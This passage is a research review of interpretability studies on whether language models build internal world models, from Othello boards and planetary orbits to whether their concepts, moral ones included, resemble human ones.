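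Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", their term for a model identifying the right positions on a board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided. But their detailed results measure how similar the models are. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without specifying which activations corresponded, and got similarity scores between 72.6% and 97.2%.

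Two models could score highly on this test without either having an accurate board. The compared models had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage more than a quarter of their predictions for random games still broke the rules. Mistral and another model, BART, had the highest score, 97.2%, though each made illegal moves about a third of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also made no interventions. Their results show that models of many designs can learn to play legally and that they develop similar activations, but the results add less to the evidence for an internal board than the 99% figure suggests.

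In Othello the moves determine the board exactly. Most of the situations that people write about are less certain, and a good predictor has to allow for several possibilities. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, studied this using poker, where players cannot see one another's cards. If h is everything in the record so far and z is a possible set of hidden facts, the ideal prediction is

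p(next | h) = Σ p(next | z, h) · p(z | h),

where the sum runs over every possible z. The last factor, p(z | h), is the belief state: how likely each possibility is, given the record. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that an opponent has a strong hand. If opponents raise 80% of the time with strong hands and 10% of the time with weak ones, the chance of a raise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

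Kamel and colleagues trained a network based on GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of Texas hold'em. They first probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, which follows from that player's cards and the shared ones. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. They then probed for the player's chance of winning with the opponents' cards hidden. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the true chance, so they accounted for about 35% of the variation.

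We learn little about uncertainty from the first result, and the second is modest. Both signals were strongest in the earliest layers. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that isn't useful for the next prediction. But early layers are also close to the input, where a nonlinear probe could most easily combine the cards itself. A single chance of winning also contains much less information than a full belief state, which would give a probability to each set of cards the opponents might hold. The main experiments included no intervention, so it is unclear whether the network uses its estimate when it predicts a bet.

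### Places and dates in ordinary text

In models trained on ordinary text, researchers have looked for facts with definite values, such as coordinates and dates. In the best-known study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave Meta's open Llama-2 models tens of thousands of names and fitted linear probes to predict coordinates and dates from the activations. With the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates across the world and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City. For dates, they accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, 89% for the release of songs, films and books, and 75% for news headlines.

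Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that even if a model's activations contained only the country of each place, a probe could learn where each country is and produce a respectable map. They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of places the probe put closer to the true location than the place being predicted, so random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when they left out the country. The probe usually placed the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not at the right point. They considered this only weak evidence that the model itself represents position.

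Barenholtz, whose comparison with word embeddings cast doubt on the detail of these maps, also tried removing information about countries. He subtracted from the 7-billion-parameter model's activations everything that a linear calculation could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe accounted for at most 1% of the variation in coordinates, but it still put places within the same country in roughly the right order, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. So the activations contain some information about where places are within a country.

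The 2023 study did include a small intervention. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of artworks. They held the neuron at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They used nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

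For places, they only switched off single neurons, which made the model worse at some predictions about geography, such as the climate type of a tropical town or the word "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna. They did not test whether moving a city on the internal map changed the model's answers about its neighbours, its climate or its distance to other cities. The interventions therefore provide more evidence about dates than about the map, which is the study's best-known result.

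### Stars on a sphere

A latitude probe fits a straight line through the activations, but the model may represent latitude along a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a probe that can fit curves and surfaces to the same Llama-2 data. The night sky is a harder case because directions in the sky form a sphere.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found the arrangement of stars that Storan and colleagues later explained with waves on a ball. They used 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and gave these to seven open models with between 32 and 235 billion parameters. They kept only the eight directions in which the activations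 varied most and fitted a linear map from those directions to positions in the sky. They tested the map by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position.

In six of the seven models, the probe accounted for 65% to 85% of the variation in position at best, depending on the model. Its typical error was 12 to 21 degrees at best. A constellation typically extends 10 to 15 degrees from its centre, so the probe often pointed to the right constellation or one beside it.

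Two results from Berdnikov and Liokumovich favour the view that the models arrange stars on a sphere, rather than on a flat chart or in a three-dimensional map of space. The models could have learned a flat chart by memorising star catalogues, which list positions using two numbers similar to longitude and latitude. On such a chart, neighbouring stars on either side of the line where 360 degrees meets 0 would be far apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for that break in the eight main directions and found no sign of it. They also found no consistent record of how far away the stars are, which a three-dimensional map would include.

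The sphere almost disappeared from the main directions when the sentences were about other things, such as who had discovered an object or what it was named after. It is also much less accurate than the coordinates the models give when asked directly. The models that can reason before answering placed most of the stars and other individual objects within one degree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven, placed more than 70% of them within one degree, although the probe found very little of the sphere in its activations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not change the models' activations to test what the sphere does, and they leave that question open.

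### Reading dates from the output alone

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did without the activations altogether. They used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector, which other programs can use for searching and sorting. For dates, they chose a few pairs of early and late texts and added up the differences between their vectors:

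d = Σ (late − early).

They then ranked the remaining texts by how closely each vector pointed in the direction d. For places, they used pairs from opposite ends of the map. Just two pairs gave a ranking of famous places that correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. This method is cruder than an ordinary probe, but it has the advantage of learning very little geography from its examples, while a probe fitted to thousands of places could learn a good deal.

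As a control, Feuerstein and colleagues built time axes from news articles that they had randomly labelled early or late. These axes ranked news from 2020 to 2025 much less accurately than axes built with the real dates. But even the axes built with real dates could order news only from between the dates of the chosen texts. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects changes in what people wrote about during a particular period, not a general sense of time. They made no intervention, since they had only the final vectors and no later stage of computation in which to look for an effect.

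### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model inferred it. This distinction matters especially for concepts close to human values. Barenholtz discusses a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Sofroniew and colleagues could identify a story character's emotion from the model's activations. They used stories that never named the emotion, to make sure they were detecting more than the word for it.

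Barenholtz ran his version of the test without generating any activations. He averaged ready-made vectors for the words in each of a set of similar stories, ignoring word order. This picked the right emotion out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. One of the original stories, about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest, doesn't contain the word "desperate" but has many words that tend to appear near it. A probe for dishonesty could likewise succeed by picking up the vocabulary of stories about liars, without distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake.

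Language models often do better than this baseline. In sentences about pain, averaged word vectors separated pain from other experiences with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The higher scores could come from a richer record of word associations or from something more like a concept of pain, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. To distinguish them, Barenholtz suggests using cases where the facts differ from what the usual vocabulary suggests.

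A failed probe is also hard to interpret, as the black and white labels in Othello show. A model might similarly represent harm to the person it is talking to separately from harm to anyone else, with no single direction for "harm". A researcher who looked only for that direction could wrongly conclude that the model had no concept of harm.

Interventions can show whether a model uses the information, but some are much more informative than others, because almost any large change to a network's activations will change its output. The Othello edits are convincing because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves each edit should add or remove, and the network's predictions matched the rules even on impossible boards. A change in the predicted decade after pinning a neuron is less specific evidence, since many kinds of disturbance might cause it.

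A comparable experiment for a moral concept would start with a story in which someone says something false by mistake. Researchers would change only the model's representation of what the speaker knew, so that the mistake became a lie. They would predict which of the model's answers should change, such as whether the speaker deserves blame, and which should stay the same, such as whether the statement was true.

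## Do models reason with these representations or with shortcuts?

The Othello edits show a network using its internal board to predict legal moves, the one task it learned. To reason with a concept, a model should also be able to work out the concept in one step and use it in the next, and to apply it to quite different questions. Models may instead rely on shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers in familiar cases without keeping track of what the question is about. For example, a child who says "eight" whenever someone mentions legs and webs can answer correctly about spiders without thinking of a spider.

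### The unspoken spider

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", most people would think of a spider before answering "8", though the word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool, the Jacobian lens, used to look for unstated steps like this one in Anthropic's Claude models. The lens finds words that a model is poised to output, whether or not it does.

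After a transformer's last layer, a fixed table converts the numbers at each position into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The numbers in the middle layers are not yet in a form that suits this table, so the lens has to translate them. If you change the numbers h at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, the final numbers at that position and at all later ones change roughly in proportion. The matrix of those proportions is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

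J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a layer's activations by J(ℓ) and then applying the usual table gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates a pattern's meaning from its effect in one sentence. Strengthening the "spider" pattern makes "8" more likely in the sentence about webs, but not in most other texts. Averaging over many texts leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the model output "spider".

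When the model reads the sentence about webs, the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns without changing the other activations, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that fitted the replacement concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

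Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then retrieves the number of legs. If the animal swap worked because the "spider" pattern already contained a little of "8" and its replacement contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan. If the model had stored a separate phrase for each fact about France, a single edit would not have changed all of these answers.

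In a larger test with sixteen kinds of question, though, the swap put the fitting answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures came where the lens had barely detected the original concept. The models may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may be bad at finding them. The lens has one pattern for each item in the model's vocabulary, so it can also miss concepts that take several words to express.

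### What a model can do without its silent words

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that the lens can read. It typically holds about 25 word patterns at a time and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test whether the model's answers depend on this small part, they built probes for the unspoken steps by another method and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

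They then deleted the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, and it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was favourable and finding answers in a passage. But Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

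Without the J-space, most of the model's next-word predictions in ordinary text stayed the same. Those that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, the model gave a plausible continuation that could have fitted almost any similar passage. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered at once, probably because it could then refer to the intermediate results it had written down.

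A model can use both kinds of processing on the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence they had inserted. All of these tasks require the model to register which language it is reading, but only the question about the author depended on the word "Spanish" in the J-space.

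The difference could matter a lot for moral concepts. A model's answers to questions about honesty might depend on a concept of honesty in the J-space, while its routine replies to customers depend on something else. If so, testing the model with questions about honesty would reveal little about how honest it is with customers.

These experiments used finished assistants, but Anthropic reports that the J-space is already present after pretraining. Post-training changes some of its content. For example, when a user mentions a dangerous dose of medicine without realising the danger, "WARNING" appears in the finished assistant's J-space while the assistant is still reading the message. In the pretrained model, it appears only once the reply has begun.

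### A map that worked examples bring into use

The fruit-grid experiment by Matsutani and colleagues showed that a few worked examples can get a model to use a representation it already has. Earlier researchers had found that open and commercial models failed to name the fruit two steps to the right of another, even when a map of the grid had formed in the activations.

The design makes simple copying difficult. The instruction gives pairs of fruits, such as "lime" and "fig", instead of the word "right", because rotating the grid would change which way is right. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 solved examples, each with its own walk and arrangement of fruits, so knowing where the lime was in one example doesn't help with the next. Nine models from seven families did better with the examples, and examples from grids of a different shape also helped.

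The map did not become more accurate, but the model now stored it in different directions, so probes that could read it when the prompt contained solved examples failed when the prompt had none. In the middle and later layers, the model also gave relatively more attention to the walk and less to the instruction.

The researchers found that deleting the map did more harm when the prompt contained solved examples, using the deletion of an equal number of unrelated directions as a comparison. A network can rebuild a map from traces left elsewhere after a single deletion, so they refitted the probe and deleted again over 20 rounds.

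Matsutani and colleagues describe this use of the map as partial. Some of the improvement may come from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidates that can't be the answer, so the same examples could teach a model both to use its map and to answer without it. It is therefore hard to say in general whether a model reasons with a concept, since adding a few lines to the prompt can change whether it does.

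### The inductive bias probe

Another way to test for shortcuts is to watch how a trained model learns something new. A few examples always fit many different rules, so the rule the model learns from them reveals its inductive bias, its existing tendency to favor some rules over others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe to measure this tendency. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not read the model's activations.

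Let x be an input, such as a list of moves, and φ(x) the state of the world that it leads to. The researchers make a small data set D by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, and attaching those labels to a sample of inputs. They train the model further on D and call the result m_D. They then do the same with many other data sets and calculate two scores:

respects state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

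distinguishes state = P( m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The probabilities are taken over data sets and over pairs of inputs that were not used for the extra training.

If a walker starts on the first of five squares in a row, the moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second square, while "right, right" leads to the third. A model that has learned about the squares should give the first two inputs the same label and should often give the third a different one. Both scores are necessary because a model that labels every input 0 would get a perfect score for respecting state without distinguishing any squares. The labels are random, so two different squares get the same label half the time, and even a perfect model would distinguish them only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

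Planets are harder because their states differ by degrees. For these, the researchers measure how well the model's answer for one input predicts its answer for another across all the data sets:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of E_D[ loss( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ].

Here h is a function, chosen from a permitted set, that converts one answer into a prediction of the other. In the planetary test, h left the answer unchanged and the loss was the squared difference, so I was minus the average squared difference between the two answers. The researchers calculate the same quantity, I*, for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. They then group the pairs of inputs by I* and average I within each group. If the model generalises as the oracle does, a graph of average I against I* is a straight line at 45 degrees.

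### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that their orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses cannot solve. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would make the same advance.

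A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. But its inductive bias was far from that of a model that generalizes according to the systems' true state. After further training on small data sets based on that state, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly identical ones.

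They then trained the network to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance from the sun. As a check, they gave the true states to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

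The details of the formulas matter little, because the search has to return something, and a strange result mostly means that no simple law fits. But the search returned a different formula each time, which supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network had learned piecemeal rules that happened to work for orbits.

A smaller test used three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the others. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although such models learn from plenty of text about Newton's law. They probably didn't recognise that the law applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025, but it illustrates a failure that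 could also affect moral concepts. A model might be able to explain what betrayal is and still not recognise a case that nobody has labelled.

### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. Their transformer predicted a legal move as its top choice 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained network of the same design, given the same small data sets, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so on this measure learning to play had made the network worse at distinguishing boards.

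The transformer was worse at distinguishing boards with different discs when they allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they allowed different moves (0.63). The other four network designs showed a gap in the same direction. When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. These networks seem to group positions by which moves can come next, which is all that their original training required.

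This is compatible with the earlier editing experiments, which tested the network's board representation only on the task it was already trained on. A network could track every disc for that task and still use a coarser grouping when trained on only 100 examples of an unfamiliar one.

Another result from Vafa and colleagues supports a less bleak reading. They trained networks to predict which colour had more discs, a question about the whole board that has little to do with legal moves. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. The earlier training had evidently taught it something useful about the board beyond which moves were legal.

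### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies two likely causes of the orbit network's failure. The first was the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed which intervals were next to each other. The network had to learn this from examples, and learned it badly. A linear probe for the coordinates accounted for 86% of their variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

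Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added noise to the positions during training, so the networks learned to recover from small errors before the errors built up and the predicted planet fell into the sun. These networks predicted orbits well but still did not represent forces precisely.

The second cause was how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's physics, two recent positions and the force are enough to find the next position. Over a short interval Δt,

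r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position measured from the sun and a is the acceleration that the sun's pull produces. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at its current speed, and the third bends its path. A network that sees only two positions has to find the third term, and so has a reason to work out the force. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

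The transformers behaved accordingly. With two positions, linear probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force but only about 90% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. With a hundred positions, they accounted for about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse. So the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, moved from Newton's approach towards Kepler's as it was given more past positions.

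The networks that saw more past positions also predicted better, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any of them. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured the ellipse. An ellipse captures a genuine regularity in orbits, but it would be the wrong curve if another star came close, whereas a calculation based on forces could take the second star into account. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model would cope with situations far outside its training.

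Their reply does not fully answer the original result. Every planet in their data orbits a sun of the same strength, so its acceleration depends only on where it is. The suns in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold in mass, and two positions are not enough to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls, because it takes at least three to show how far the path has bent. The evidence for forces also comes from linear probes, so we don't know whether these transformers would use the forces on a new task. They might not, since the models in the fruit-grid experiment had a readable map and made little use of it.

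### Rooms described in words

Orbit networks learn from numbers, and their failures may not carry over to models that learn from language. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models on questions about 100 simulated houses, using written descriptions in eight languages. The easiest questions were about facts concerning a single object. For others, the models had to work out how the room would look from another viewpoint, identify what had changed after a series of events, or give a full list of which objects were in or on which others.

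Every model that got more than 40% of the easiest questions right in a language scored less than half as well on the viewpoint questions in that language. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the easiest questions right but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions. Most models did somewhat better on questions about events than on viewpoint questions, so difficulty did not simply increase with each level.

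One result looks very much like a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered yes-or-no questions about rotation correctly 90% of the time in English but only 0% to 3% of the time in most other languages. If the model were rotating an internal representation of the room, its accuracy should not depend so heavily on the language of the question.

The general drop is harder to interpret, because people's scores dropped too. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. They correctly answered about 41% of the questions about events, but none of the viewpoint questions in any language. Skipped questions counted as wrong, so the zero may partly reflect people giving up. Even so, it would be wrong to conclude from it that people have no concept of a room. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of holding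 a described scene in memory and changing it.

If they are right, models should do better when they write out their reasoning, and some did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 10% to 43% on viewpoint questions when it reasoned step by step, but Qwen2.5-7B got 16 percentage points worse. Most of the models tested were small, and some were older commercial models such as GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

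### Models as simulators

A model of change over time should be able to predict the effects of an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Word to World* by having language models simulate text-based environments. When an agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, the model has to produce the response the real program would give. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the program's response exactly.

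They also tested longer sequences by letting agents carry out whole tasks inside a simulation run by a fine-tuned model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Replay success relative to real |
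|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The fine-tuned model did more than memorise layouts. In the household environment, agents succeeded about as often in its simulation as in the real program, even in types of room absent from its training. The shop was harder to simulate because a search can return almost anything, and the simulation drifted from the real catalogue. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

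The simulations were also less reliable for agents that behaved unusually. The recorded sessions used for training all came from GPT-4o, which usually acted sensibly. In one version of the science environment, the ratio was only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions often had little to do with the task. It rose to 0.81 when the training sessions came from four different agents.

The fine-tuned model was trained on at least 40,000 recorded sessions in each of these environments, so its scores show what a language model can learn about a small world from direct experience. The first two columns are better evidence of what a language model had already learned. Three examples led to large gains in three of the four environments, which suggests that Claude already had much of the relevant knowledge. But some of the gain may have come from seeing how the program words its responses, since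 only exact matches counted.

An imperfect simulation can still be useful before an action that can't be undone. When Li and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) had agents in the shop simulate a purchase before making it, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 5.5 percentage points. A model needs the same ability to foresee results when it considers whether its plan will hurt someone, though harm is much harder to check than a purchase.

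## Are the models' concepts the same as ours?

The third premise of the argument about values is that models' concepts, including moral ones, resemble human ones. Otherwise, a model could reason well with its concepts and still classify different things as harm than people would. The best-known reason to expect a resemblance is alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

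In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explains the idea using trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything the trees do, but there would be no simple way to pick out the trees in it. By contrast, neural networks trained to predict often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that real systems can't store so much detail, so they keep a summary. Most facts about a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, have no detectable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes them out. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant far away, and if the summary changes little with the exact meaning of "far away". The distance can also be in time or along a chain of causes.

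*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems can be described by a short summary of what matters far away from them. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, John Maxwell distinguished a weak and a strong version of the last claim. The weak version is that there is a manageable number of useful summaries, and that ours are among those a capable learner would find. The strong version is that each thing has only one natural summary. Maxwell accepts the weak version but thinks the existence of competing schools in science counts against the strong one.

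Wentworth himself argues in that discussion that natural concepts are discrete. People near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who have one will not have slightly different versions of it. He points out that we can learn what someone means by a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if there were countless similar meanings to choose from.

### When one learner's concept must contain another's

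*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations, and let Λ be a hidden variable that a learner uses to explain them. In the exact case, Λ is a natural latent if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

and

Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.

The first condition means that once you know Λ, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. The second means that you can work out Λ from either set alone. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two very long runs of tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias meets both conditions almost exactly. Once you know the bias, the first run doesn't help you predict the second, and you can estimate the bias from either run. The exact order of heads and tails in the first run fails the second condition, because you can't work it out from the second run.

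Suppose another learner makes the same predictions about the tosses but explains them with a different variable, Λ′, which meets only the first condition. Given Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) both equal Λ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Λ′ therefore determines Λ, so the second learner's concept must include the coin's bias, though it may include other things too.

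It is less clear that moral concepts meet the conditions. If X₁ is how a man behaves at work and X₂ is how he behaves at home, his honesty may explain much of the connection between them. But some people keep honest accounts at work and lie to their families, so his behavior in one setting may not be enough to tell how honest he is.

Wentworth compared human values to the branching patterns of trees, since both are properties of a natural kind of object. In 2020 he estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values. He later said he was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that the values themselves are. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, similarly describes some of the inputs to human values as plausibly natural. It describes a specific moral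 outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, as unlikely to be.

### Moons, robins and cheetahs

The evidence is best for ordinary objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 67 base models. They gave each model a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and looked at the activations from which the model would produce "moon". Descriptions avoid the ambiguity of words like "bat". Llama 3 70B, the model they studied most closely, gave the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

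They then used its activations to predict human judgments and compared the results with those from word embeddings and from sense vectors, which give each meaning of a word its own vector.

| Test | Word embeddings | Sense vectors | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pairs (correlation with people's ratings) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 43% | 50% | 52% |
| Sorting objects into categories | 78% | 85% | 91% |

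The first row is good evidence against mere word matching. "Coffee" and "cup" often occur together, so a system that relied on how often words appear together would rate them as very similar, but people don't.

In the odd-one-out test, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the best possible score is about 68% because people disagree with one another. The language model covered a little over half the distance between those two scores, while word embeddings covered 30% of it and sense vectors 48%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. The people had been looking at pictures, and text may contain too little about how things look. Xu and colleagues note that people blind from birth also learn about colour mainly by inference.

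The model also captured differences of degree. People had rated the members of categories on particular features, such as animals by speed. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings was 0.82.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. They grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 models and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using each model's best layer, the average score across models was about 0.55. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 0.60, and some word embeddings did about as well as recent models. So word associations alone can be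 enough for a model to match human categories this well.

Shani and colleagues found much less agreement between models and people about which members of a category are typical. People consider a dress typical clothing and a plaster much less so, but for most models the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2. These correlations came from the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each word before its first layer. Xu and colleagues used activations from a model that had read a description in context, which is a fairer test of what it can represent. The two results are compatible because the fixed vectors contain little of the fine structure of human categories, but the model can construct much of it when the context requires it.

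A third claim from Shani and colleagues would be awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis if it were right. They argue that models group things more efficiently than people do, which would mean that efficiency leads away from human concepts. They score a set of groups by

L = I(X;C) + β · D,

where a lower score is better. I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is one bit. D is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group, and β sets how much this counts. The models' groups scored better than the human categories. But the distances are between the models' own vectors, and the sorting method works by making those distances small, so human categories could hardly have won.

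### Do models agree with one another?

If concepts are natural, models that differ in design and training should converge on them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, models that named more than 70% of the described objects arranged their concepts similarly, while the arrangements of models that named less than 50% varied. Models whose arrangements were closer to that of Llama 3 70B also did better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But these models had learned from similar text, which could explain their agreement as easily as the structure of the world could.

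In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, even those trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. Global measures, which compare all the relations between items at once, give wider networks higher scores even when the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

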